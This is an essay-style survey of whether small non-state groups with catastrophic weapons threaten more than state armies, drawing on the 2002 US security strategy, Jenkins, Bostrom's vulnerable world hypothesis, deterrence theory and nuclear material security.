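# Whether small groups with catastrophic weapons are a greater security threat than the armed forces of states

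## What does it mean to say that small groups threaten more than armies do?

*The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002) said that the country was menaced "less by fleets and armies than by catastrophic technologies in the hands of ...". A president uses this document to tell Congress what endangers the country and how the government will respond. President George W. Bush's administration published it in September 2002, a year after nineteen members of al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners. Since 1945 scientists and security analysts had wondered whether a handful of people with the right weapon could endanger a country as an army can. The Bush administration judged such groups to be the greater threat, and the policies that followed included the invasion of Iraq.

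Bush supported the comparison in his cover letter by arguing that small groups had become more dangerous to America and armies less so. Enemies once needed "great armies and great industrial capabilities" to endanger the country, he wrote, but networks of individuals could now do great harm for less than the price of one tank. He also called American military strength unparalleled, counted Russia as a partner against terrorism, and saw the best chance since the seventeenth century of a world in which great powers compete in peace. The comparison could therefore have been true in 2002 even if small groups had become no more dangerous, because no foreign army was likely to attack the United States. It could also stop being true if the great powers became hostile to one another. And it describes only the position of the United States; a government with a stronger, hostile neighbour has good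 reason to consider armies the greater threat.

Bush wrote in the letter that America's enemies "are seeking" weapons of mass destruction, so the danger he described was that the few might acquire them. He did not specify who the few were, but the letter pairs terrorists with tyrants and promises defences against ballistic missiles, which suggests that he also had small hostile governments in mind. Analysts have since argued over the narrower claim that groups with no government behind them threaten more than armies do.

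### The terms

A small group is a non-state actor, from one person to an organisation of some thousands, that acts without the resources of a government. The last condition matters most, because it excludes small teams that work for a state, such as three agents carrying a bomb that their government built.

A catastrophic technology is one that could let its user kill many thousands of people or cripple a society in one attack. Nuclear weapons qualify, as would a contagious and deadly engineered virus or a cyberattack that shut down a country's electricity for weeks.

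"Weapons of mass destruction", or WMD, is a legal and political label for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons (the last kind scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion). The label applies however many people an attack kills. The anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in the autumn of 2001 killed five people and count as a WMD attack, while the hijackings of 11 September do not. The term also has broader uses. Three months after the hijackings, *A Fair Foreign Policy Is the Best Defense* (Bird and Sherwin, 2001) said that the terrorists had turned aircraft into weapons of mass destruction, and American criminal law extends the phrase to ordinary bombs. A count of WMD attacks is therefore a poor guide to how many people such attacks kill.

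Conventional military power means the non-nuclear armed forces of states: armies, navies, air forces and their missiles. The 2002 phrase "fleets and armies" refers to these forces. The comparison excludes the nuclear arsenals of states, so a person can consistently believe that small groups endanger the United States more than foreign armies do, and that nuclear war between states is a greater danger than either.

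### From Oppenheimer to Joy

The idea began with the atomic bomb. Philip Morrison, a physicist who had helped to assemble the bombs on the Pacific island of Tinian, told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) how they had changed warfare. In an ordinary raid on Japan, B-29 bombers left the island every fifteen seconds for an hour and a half, supported by tens of thousands of specialists and fuelled from tankers in the harbour. The atomic raids used about 25 people from the Los Alamos laboratory, a few huts and a guarded building, yet one plane with one bomb wrecked a city more thoroughly than a thousand planes had.

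Morrison saw that using such a weapon took far fewer people than before, though making one still took the Manhattan Project, with more than 100,000 workers. According to Time's *Terribly More Terrible*, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, told senators that atomic weapons would be "very cheap" in ten or twenty years. But a weapon that is cheap for a government that already owns reactors and enrichment plants can still be far out of reach for anyone without them.

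In 1946, at a closed hearing, someone asked Oppenheimer whether three or four men could smuggle the parts of an atomic bomb into New York and blow up the city. "Of course it could be done," he answered, "and people could destroy New York." A senator then asked how to detect a bomb hidden in a city, and Oppenheimer replied, "A screwdriver". His biographers Bird and Sherwin (2005), in *Robert Oppenheimer, the Bomb, and Nuclear Insecurity*, explain that the inspector would have to open every crate and suitcase. The exact words of his reply are uncertain, because their 2001 article quotes it as "With a screwdriver". Oppenheimer later persuaded the Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem, and its "Screwdriver Report" was still classified in 2001.

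Writers often cite the exchange as the first warning of nuclear terrorism, but neither version records whom the three or four men worked for. In the early Cold War American officials feared that the Soviet Union would smuggle bombs into the country, and their concern about terrorist groups dates from at least 1972, according to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Terrorism*. Oppenheimer's remedy was also aimed at states. He wanted an international authority to own every uranium mine and atomic plant in the world, as protection against "irresponsible governments". Bird and Sherwin added in 2005 that he would now put Osama bin Laden's followers on the list. In 1946 Oppenheimer affirmed that a few people could deliver a bomb, which is a separate question from whether they could get one without a government's help.

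*High Technology Terrorism and Surrogate War* (Jenkins, 1975), a paper from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the US government, focuses on small groups acting on their own account. Brian Michael Jenkins predicted that the balance of military power, by which he meant the capacity to inflict damage, would "shift away from armies toward smaller armed groups". Governments would keep their superiority in conventional forces but lose their monopoly of large-scale violence, and small groups would use their new power in ways that tanks and warships could do little to counter.

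Jenkins gave two technological reasons. The first was that modern societies had become easier to hurt. A single armed man could hold 300 airline passengers hostage at 37,000 feet. Accidental fires in railway tank cars had several times forced people to evacuate towns, and an arsonist could do the same. The second was that armies were shrinking guided missiles until one soldier with little training could carry and fire them. The American Redeye, which homes in on the heat of an aircraft's engines, weighed under 30 pounds and was about four feet long. Terrorists had already turned up near Rome's airport with its Soviet counterpart, the SA-7. The West German army alone expected to have 50,000 rounds of one new anti-tank missile, and Jenkins reasoned that some weapons made in such numbers would end up outside military hands. Defences existed, but applying them everywhere would subject people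 to the kind of control that travellers put up with in airports.

Jenkins also thought that open war between states was becoming too destructive and too expensive to be worth starting. He counted twelve major conflicts between nations since the Second World War, which lasted less than six months on average. The nine since the Korean War had averaged nineteen days, and most had ended in ceasefires that the great powers arranged or imposed. A government that still wanted to hurt a rival might therefore turn to what Jenkins called surrogate warfare, in which it could cheaply pay terrorists to attack and then deny any involvement.

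This part of the paper has aged worst. Jenkins left Vietnam and the wars against colonial rule out of his averages, and in 1980 Iraq invaded Iran, starting an eight-year war. Surrogate warfare also makes it harder to compare small groups with states, since a group that fights with a government's missiles gets its power from that government.

Although Jenkins forecast the shift in power, he thought conventional wars would probably produce more casualties "than all the world's terrorists put together". He compared the terrorism of his day with the two world wars, in which, by his figures, about 23 million soldiers and between 26 and 34 million civilians died. A future of "many Ulsters", meaning many conflicts like the one then under way in Northern Ireland, could be far less bloody than the previous sixty years. He expected the change to be political. Frightened governments would be tempted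 by repression, some countries would break apart, and armies might become "increasingly irrelevant as providers of national security".

The two forecasts fit together because most of the weapons Jenkins described could not have killed on the scale of a war. A shoulder-fired missile can bring down an airliner and kill several hundred people, but that is far short of a catastrophic technology as defined above. He wrote about nuclear weapons mostly as a means of blackmail, since he doubted that terrorists generally wanted mass killing. The growing power he described was the power to disrupt a society and force concessions from its government, while Bush's sentence of 2002 concerns a much larger danger. Jenkins remained sceptical about that larger danger. In a paired debate, *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016), he called the threat overblown, while John Lauder, a former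 head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, called it a growing one.

Arguments about the threat from small groups shifted from disruption to mass killing in the years just before the attacks of 2001. In "Terrorism, Technology, and the Socioeconomics of Death" (1997), Martin Shubik, an economist and game theorist at Yale, asked how many people a small and determined group could kill. He treated this number as rising with technology, and biological weapons worried him most.

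Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached a far larger audience through the magazine *Wired*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction "within the reach of individuals or small groups", because these fields require neither large facilities nor rare raw materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the danger knowledge-enabled mass destruction. If Joy was right, making such a weapon would soon take as few people as using it, and the obstacle that had protected cities since 1945 would disappear. But this was a forecast, and he had no example of a small group that had done it. Part of his fear also concerned accidents and self-copying machines, which could cause harm without an attacker. People have disputed ever since whether knowledge alone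 is enough without practical skill and a working laboratory.

### Five ways to outweigh an army

"A greater threat" can mean several things, so Jenkins could expect power to move to small groups while armies continued to do most of the killing. People who disagree about the 2002 claim often mean different things by the phrase.

The simplest measure is deaths in a typical year. The figures are easy to look up, and Jenkins used this measure when he compared terrorists with the world wars. It works well for dangers that recur but badly for rare disasters, because this year's figures don't include the deaths from a nuclear bomb that will destroy a city next year.

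Expected harm is meant to deal with rare disasters. It is an average over all the things that might happen, each weighted by its chance:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm done by a success

Security officials use similar formulas. One of them, Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, appears in *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and global security. Threat covers who might attack and what they can do, vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let an attack through, and consequence covers the damage. The federation warns that AI may raise all three at once, and that it may make both hostile states and non-state actors more capable.

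The figures in the following example are invented. They compare a war with an attack by a small group.

| | War | Attack by a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any one year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 million | 10 million |
| Average deaths per year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one in a decade | about 10% | about 1% |
| Chance of at least one in a century | about 63% | about 10% |

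If the war has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without it is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%, which leaves about a 10% chance of at least one war in a decade. The war and the attack have the same expected harm, yet someone who lives to eighty will more likely than not see the war and will very probably never see the attack. In roughly nine decades out of ten neither happens, so the record for those decades contains no deaths from either.

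The formula also distinguishes between dangers with the same overall probability. A 0.1% yearly chance of a successful attack could come from one attempt every ten years with a 1% chance of success, or from one attempt every year with a 0.1% chance. A government might do best to make success even harder in the first case, but it has more to gain from finding the attackers in the second, because they keep trying.

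The arithmetic has two weaknesses. The first is that its factors are not independent, because attackers adapt. A weapon that becomes easier to make will attract more people to try it, and guarding one target sends them to another. The second, more serious weakness is that nobody can measure the chance of something that has never happened. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of the invented attack at 1% and another at 0.01%. The first then expects 100,000 deaths a year and the second expects 1,000. Ten years without an attack will hardly settle the argument, since the first analyst thought such a decade 90% likely and the second thought it 99.9% likely. Wars have left a long record to estimate from, but catastrophic attacks by small groups have not, so comparing their expected harm means comparing a rough measurement with something closer to a guess.

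Some people compare worst cases and give probability almost no weight. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, argued in the Belfer Center's *The Armageddon Test* that believing there is "a one percent possibility" of a successful nuclear terrorist attack is enough reason to take the threat seriously. This is reasonable in one respect, because many years without an attack would not make up for the loss of a city. But Mowatt-Larssen did not say what period his one percent covered, and a 1% chance per year is a much greater danger than a 1% chance ever. Worst-case reasoning also applies to armies. A conventional war between nuclear powers can escalate, and a nuclear exchange would destroy many cities, while a terrorist bomb would destroy one. Judged by worst cases, then, small groups are a greater threat than states only if they can start something that spreads by itself, such as an epidemic.

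One threat can also be greater than another because it is harder to deter. A government that sends its army abroad has a capital, an economy and forces of its own to lose, while a small group may have nothing that its victim can threaten. If two enemies are equally strong, the one that does not fear retaliation is more dangerous. But the difficulty of deterring an enemy mainly affects how to handle it, and is a poor guide to how much harm it will do. Deterrence also complicates the other measures. If foreign armies kill few Americans in a typical year, that may be partly because the United States treats them as a serious threat and spends heavily on deterring them.

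The remaining question is how much harm the next dollar would prevent. Take the invented war and attack again, with 10,000 expected deaths a year from each. Suppose that another billion dollars for disease surveillance and laboratory security would cut the chance of the attack by a tenth, and that the same billion, added to a defence budget already hundreds of times larger, would cut the chance of war by a thousandth. The first purchase would save 1,000 expected lives a year and the second would save 10. A government could reasonably make the first purchase even if it thought war was several times more dangerous than the attack. These figures don't justify disbanding the army, because they describe the value of an extra billion spent on defence, and the first billion may have prevented much more harm.

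## Why might small groups be harder to deter than states?

The 2002 strategy stated that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy". Those concepts came from the Cold War. Soviet leaders knew that if they attacked the United States, they could lose their cities, factories, army and their own lives. American radar would have shown where the missiles came from. The United States also had only one enemy of that size to watch.

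A small group can be harder to deter than a state because it may own nothing worth bombing, and its members may expect to die in the attack. The victims may also never learn who attacked them. The world has about 200 states, nine of them with nuclear weapons, but nobody knows how many groups and individuals would kill on a large scale if they could. A government therefore cannot direct its threats at all of them.

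In 1961 the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of deterring an enemy. Deterrence by punishment prevents an attack by threatening retaliation, while deterrence by denial prevents it by making it unlikely to succeed or do much harm. Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva applied both ideas to terrorist groups in *Deterring Terrorism* (2005). Either kind works only on an enemy who understands the threat and gives some weight to costs. For punishment to work, the defender must also be able to reach something the enemy values more than what it expects to gain by attacking, and the enemy must believe that the defender will strike back if attacked and hold off if not. Deterrence by punishment is therefore a kind of bargain, and it is impossible if the two sides can find no outcome that both prefer to fighting.

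Deterrence by punishment is weaker against attackers who have nothing to lose or are hard to identify, but deterrence by denial works almost as well against them as against anyone else. A reinforced cockpit door stops a hijacker even if he wants to die and nobody knows who he is. Large numbers of attackers weaken both kinds of deterrence, because a government has only so many investigators and soldiers to carry out its threats, and a defence that stops 99 attempts in 100 will fail sooner or later if people keep trying.

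### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, presents an extreme version of this argument. He starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. It later turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement would have been enough to make one.

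Szilard could hardly have kept such a discovery secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and each explanation would have spread the knowledge further. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, the students and professors it shut out would have guessed at the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the answer for themselves. No government could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the country either. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant police surveillance.

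Nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make, but the next invention might not be. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

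The semi-anarchic condition has three features. States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom calls these people the apocalyptic residual. He expects their reasons to include ideological hatred, revenge, delusion and curiosity about what would happen.

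Bostrom says the world has a "type-1 vulnerability" if a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people willing to destroy civilisation make its devastation extremely likely, given limited preventive policing and global governance. The easier the technology is to use, the less harm each use has to do for the world to be vulnerable. Bostrom doubts that the world would be vulnerable in this way if five semi-skilled people could build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year, since most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend the year making a germ that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

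Bostrom argues that punishment would not be enough to deter small groups with catastrophic weapons, even if the police were certain to catch every culprit, because some people would accept the penalty. His general remedy is to intercept attackers while they prepare, which could require mass surveillance.

Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis also covers dangers from governments. If nuclear submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, either superpower could have destroyed the other's arsenal by striking first, and each would have had reason to strike before the other did. Deterrence between states has depended on technology too, and a new invention could weaken it.

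### The arithmetic of many actors

If N people each have a chance p of carrying out a catastrophic attack in a given year, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is willing to carry out a catastrophic attack, which gives 8,000 people. If 1% of them are able to try, 80 people are both willing and able. If each has an independent 1% chance of success per year, the chance that all 80 fail in a given year is 0.99 to the eightieth power, or about 45%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 55% per year.

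| Share of the willing who are able | Number willing and able | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | about 55% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 8% | about 55% |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | about 0.8% | about 8% |

(The 0.8 is an average. It describes a world that usually has one such person and sometimes has none.)

Whether catastrophe is close to certain within a decade or fairly unlikely therefore depends on the share of people who are able to cause it. A change in the share who are willing would affect the risk just as much, but human motives probably don't change as fast as ability, since a new tool can make a task a hundred times more accessible in a few years. Neither share is known. Bostrom calls it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but he has no measurement to support the figure.

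The formula also shows why governments find it easier to tolerate a few dangerous states than many dangerous groups. To keep the yearly risk at 1% with nine possible attackers, each must have no more than about a one in 900 chance of attacking in a given year. With 8,000 possible attackers, that limit falls to about one in 800,000. Threats and treaties might achieve the first limit, but the second requires extraordinarily good defences or a technology that very few people can use.

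Real attackers would not act independently of one another. A successful attack would show others that it could be done and push governments to block the method it used. The yearly figures are therefore least reliable after the first attack.

Halving the number of willing people would reduce the risk by less than half. In the invented example, cutting their number from 80 to 40 lowers the yearly risk from 55% to 33%. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next technology will be. Killing 15% of humanity would take about 1,200 successful attackers if each can kill a million people, but only two if each can kill a billion. Bostrom treats each tenfold step in destructiveness as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual then prevents devastation only if the number of attackers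 required lies between the old total and the new one, which is a small part of the range.

The residual can also grow. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković objects to treating it as a fixed list of people and proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant part of it. His main example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a Chinese astrophysicist watches Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but Ćirković uses it to warn that heavier surveillance and policing may radicalise more people, even when a government introduces them with good intentions.

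### Willing people may lack the skill

The example gives willing people a 1% chance of being able, which assumes that the wish to kill is unrelated to skill. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the two may be negatively correlated. He points out that a person who could release a plague today is probably a disciplined molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. If skill is ten times rarer among the willing than the example assumes, the number of people both willing and able falls from 80 to 8, and the yearly risk falls from 55% to about 8%.

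Many known terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to count against the idea that people who want to carry out such attacks rarely have the skill. Amodei replies that if an attack takes great skill, those who succeed will be skilled, even if few of those who want to try are. He contrasts this with school shootings, which take little skill and attract a different sort of attacker.

Amodei fears that AI will give disturbed loners the skill to cause harm that only a biologist could cause before. Such people have tended to lack that skill, but this protects others only while the skill stays scarce. He worries more about large actors than small ones when it comes to seizing power, because whoever seizes it must overcome everyone else. But weak actors, who outnumber strong ones, can cause destruction if attack is much easier than defence.

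Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is that people who could use a weapon may not choose to. Germs are likely to infect the attacker, are hard to aim at chosen victims and don't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Months of careful work may be more than a disturbed person can manage. Killers also follow fashions. Serial murder was common in the 1970s and 1980s, mass shootings became more common later, and Amodei knows of no technological change that explains the shift.

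He calls this "very flimsy protection", because fashions change and because an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". That is true of the motive, but the person who has it must still succeed. In the invented example, one willing and able person creates a yearly risk of 1%. One such person is enough to destroy a city or start a pandemic only if the weapon has become so easy to use that the attack will probably succeed.

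### Do terrorists want mass casualties?

In the same year that Jenkins forecast a shift of power to small armed groups, he became the best-known sceptic of the idea that terrorists want to kill on a mass scale. He concluded that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead", a line Judith Miller quotes in *Catastrophe Update*. According to an official abstract of his *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975), he reasoned that a terrorist's power lies in spreading fear and winning publicity, and that almost anything with the word "nuclear" attached would do both. For that reason, he took the possibility of a nuclear hoax seriously. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976), he added that mass casualties could alienate the population, and he placed the detonation of a nuclear bomb among the least likely terrorist threats.

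*The Consequences of Nuclear Terrorism* (1979), written for a colloquium commissioned by the CIA and the Defense Department, gives reasons why a group might hold back from mass killing. Killing thousands could disgust the people the group claims to represent and build public support for a government crackdown. It could also split the group, and a member who thought the plan unwise might betray the others. Using the threat of a massacre to win concessions is also difficult. Threatening to destroy a city to free a few prisoners seems out of proportion, no government will agree to abolish itself, and a group that hands over its bomb can no longer enforce its demands.

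The record up to 1979 fitted this account. The deadliest incident that Jenkins listed was a 1978 fire in an Iranian cinema, which killed more than 400 people. Nobody claimed responsibility, and Jenkins thought this might show that groups still feared the blame for mass murder. He also noticed that the groups with the money, expertise and organisation for a nuclear attack were the ones most likely to make political calculations. This is another reason to expect a negative correlation between willingness and ability, in organisations as well as individuals.

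But Jenkins allowed for exceptions to this restraint. In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (1977), he wrote that new kinds of adversaries might appear who were more likely to take nuclear action. Two years later he described some of them: groups with "millennial visions" and few earthly supporters to alienate, groups that no longer saw their opponents as human, and groups close to defeat that would destroy what they could not have.

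Miller reports that almost twenty years after Jenkins coined his maxim, his former RAND colleague Bruce Hoffman challenged it. The number of religious terrorist organisations was growing at the time, and they went from almost none of the foreign terrorist organisations in 1980 to almost half in 1998, according to State Department figures that Trager and Zagorcheva cite. A group that believes it answers to God may care less about public opinion, though religion doesn't in itself make a group want mass death. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had an apocalyptic creed, and al-Qaeda showed little restraint on 11 September 2001. Jenkins's maxim still describes most groups, but the argument for fearing small groups concerns the exceptions.

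Restraint also depends on whether groups judge correctly what will help them. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms studied every foreign terrorist organisation that the State Department had designated since 2001. Those that attacked civilian targets more often than military ones tended not to achieve their policy aims, whatever those aims were. This gives a political group good reason to limit killing civilians. But many of these groups went on attacking civilians, so either they misjudged the effect or they wanted something other than the policies they demanded. Both possibilities make the restraint Jenkins described less dependable.

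### Groups that governments can punish

Trager and Zagorcheva argue that deterrence can work against terrorists. They first answer the objection that terrorists are irrational, citing the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that "much less than full rationality is needed" for deterrence to work. A group need only give some weight to what it stands to lose, and most groups choose their methods to serve goals they have ranked by importance.

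Their next point is that an attack is a long process involving many people, some of whom are less committed than the person who dies in it. The hijackers of 2001 needed money, visas, housing and flying lessons. Someone at any stage will give up if:

chance of punishment × cost of punishment > chance of success × benefit of success

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plotter values success at 100 and punishment at −50. Early in the plot, with a 5% chance of success, his expected benefit is 5, so a chance of punishment above 10% is enough to deter him. On the last morning, with a 90% chance of success, his expected benefit is 90, and even certain punishment would not stop him. Governments should therefore aim their threats at the early stages of plots and at helpers such as financiers. In these terms, the apocalyptic residual are people for whom no available punishment is large enough.

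Groups that hold territory have something to lose. Before the American invasion of 2001, al-Qaeda worked from known bases in Afghanistan, and the Abu Sayyaf Group had bases on two Philippine islands. Governments that supply or shelter terrorists are even easier to find, and Trager and Zagorcheva expect that powerful states will still be able to deter these governments from supporting large attacks. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that a government that gave terrorists a nuclear weapon could not count on staying anonymous.

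A group without bases may still have a cause that it values more than its members' lives. In the southern Philippines, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front wanted concessions for its own region. The American and Philippine governments granted some and made clear that they would withdraw them if the group worked with al-Qaeda. Trager and Zagorcheva call this holding political goals at risk. Most of the 42 groups then on the American list of terrorist organisations cared chiefly about local conflicts, which made such bargains possible. Trager and Zagorcheva thought that only parts of the al-Qaeda network were too committed and too opposed to American interests to be deterred.

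Even a large number of groups can sometimes help the defender. A government that lacks the resources to fight every group can promise to concentrate on whichever is most dangerous, which gives each group a reason to be a little less violent than the others. This can work only with groups that want to survive.

The article's example of Hezbollah has held up less well. After heavy fighting in 1996, the Lebanese movement agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged in 2005 that the bargain had generally limited the conflict, but a full-scale war broke out the following summer. Hezbollah also gets money and weapons from Iran, so it is not a small group in the strict sense. Trager and Zagorcheva themselves warn of "temporary deterrence", in which a group stays quiet while it prepares a larger attack. Some groups also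 want retaliation, because they gain recruits when it kills bystanders.

Their strongest evidence thus concerns organisations with land, local ambitions or a patron. It gives little reason to think that governments can deter the people Bostrom has in mind. Al-Qaeda was one of dozens of organisations, but it carried out the deadliest terrorist attack in history, so the share of groups that governments can deter may be much larger than the share of harm they can prevent. Denial is still useful against everyone, because attackers who cannot do much damage have less reason to try. They may look for less protected targets, however, as al-Qaeda did when it bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998.

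Deterrence also works less reliably against states than the comparison with small groups implies. Participants in the 1979 colloquium assumed that more than a dozen additional countries would have nuclear weapons by 1990, but they worried less about those countries than about terrorists. Jenkins thought they might be exaggerating how rational states are, just as they exaggerated how irrational terrorists are. Edward Rhodes, quoted by Trager and Zagorcheva, reviewed research on conventional deterrence and concluded that such deterrence "will regularly fail" even when a government has made its commitments clear.

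### Has the power of small groups grown?

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubts that ever smaller groups are becoming able to do ever more damage, the trend that makes Bostrom's scenario alarming. Many people in the technology industry were saying that guns, bombs, poisons, germs, aircraft and computer hacking made this possible, but Hanson had not yet seen a data series that showed the trend for any of these harms.

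He added two remarks in support. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, had plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality. The index rises ever more steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

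The cinema fire of 1978 fits Kelly's claim, since arson is an ancient method and few modern terrorist attacks have killed more people. The attacks of 11 September fit it less well, because nineteen men killed an average of about 150 people each and needed airliners and skyscrapers to do it. Still, anyone who says that small groups have been growing steadily deadlier needs to provide the data Hanson asks for.

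Bostrom's hypothesis concerns a technology that nobody has invented yet, so it doesn't depend on such a trend. Nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from a graph of deaths from bombs up to 1944. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had long experience with weapons and had taught physics and chemistry, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Hanson replies that if a danger is extreme, unlikely and absent from the historical record, governments will find it hard to weigh against the equally extreme and unlikely dangers of giving themselves more power.

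Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which humanity is extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes its own destruction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. The two hypotheses differ on how likely humanity is to discover what Nielsen calls recipes for ruin, which are simple, easily executed and immensely destructive. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could make a little oxygen and a strong spark and set the sands alight, and the burning magnesium would draw more oxygen from the carbon dioxide.

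Nielsen leaves open whether Earth has recipes of this kind. He argues that the answer depends on accidents of history as well as the laws of physics. For instance, whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems already recognise it.

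## How likely is a small group to obtain a nuclear weapon?

There is no evidence that a small group has ever had a nuclear weapon. For decades, scholars of nuclear proliferation, the spread of these weapons to more countries, argued mainly about governments. In 1981 Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, published a paper subtitled *More May Be Better*. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), its main claims include that a gradual spread is better than none and that nuclear weapons make governments cautious, especially weak ones. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied that more would be worse because new nuclear states lack the organisation to control their weapons. Both cases appear in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which later had a new edition. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the new edition in The National Interest,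 criticised it for keeping its "rationalist fallacies".

Waltz relied on deterrence, so his argument applies to people who run a country and could lose it, but not to a guard who sells uranium or the group that buys it. Sagan made this objection in *Sagan Responds* in 2010, pointing out that the word "terrorism" did not appear in Waltz's latest essay. He wrote that jihadis, left-wing radicals and apocalyptic cults had all tried to get nuclear weapons, and that more proliferation would improve their chances. Waltz thought it odd, in *Waltz Responds*, to stop worrying about the strong and start worrying about "puny new nuclear states and terrorists".

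Litwak notes in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* that the attacks of September 2001 drew attention to the connection between proliferation and terrorism. A small group could steal a weapon or its ingredients, buy them from thieves, or receive them from a government. In his study of how to deter states from letting terrorists get a bomb, Michael Levi distinguishes transfers that a government authorises from breaches of its security. The cautious governments Waltz describes might never authorise a transfer but could still suffer a breach.

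Sagan's claim is plausible, since each new nuclear state adds storage sites, employees and a government that might give a group a weapon. But the number of nuclear states is a crude measure of the danger. Bunn (2006) argues in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* that thieves will choose the most weakly guarded sites, so a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is little more dangerous than one with enough for ten. Countries without nuclear weapons can also have material that thieves want. A new nuclear state with excellent security might add less to the danger than a poorly guarded research reactor in a country without nuclear weapons.

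### The bottleneck is the material

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium separated from used reactor fuel. Producing either is beyond even the most sophisticated terrorist organisation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). A group that wants a bomb therefore depends on fissile material made by a state, even if that state is trying to stop it. Nuclear weapons thus don't fit Bill Joy's fear that knowledge alone could enable mass destruction.

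Highly enriched uranium is hard to obtain only because governments guard it. The world had about 1.39 million kilograms of it in 2013, according to the center, and a bomb takes a tiny fraction of that.

Experts disagree about whether a small group could build a bomb once it had fissile material. Bunn cites a 1977 American government study which concluded that a small group without access to secret literature could possibly build a crude one. Several weapons scientists think this underestimates the difficulty. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller 2010) quotes the Swiss physicists Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, who concluded that the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group". Stephen Younger, who once directed nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos, called the idea "far-fetched at best" for terrorists working in isolation with poor equipment. But no group can build a bomb without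 fissile material, however good its scientists are. Guarding the material is also more practical than recovering it, because a government knows where its stocks are but would have to search the world for anything that went missing.

### Sellers without buyers

By 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had recorded eighteen seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that the countries concerned confirmed. There were other cases that governments would not confirm. Security was sometimes so poor that a Russian military prosecutor concluded after one theft that potatoes were better guarded than the nuclear material.

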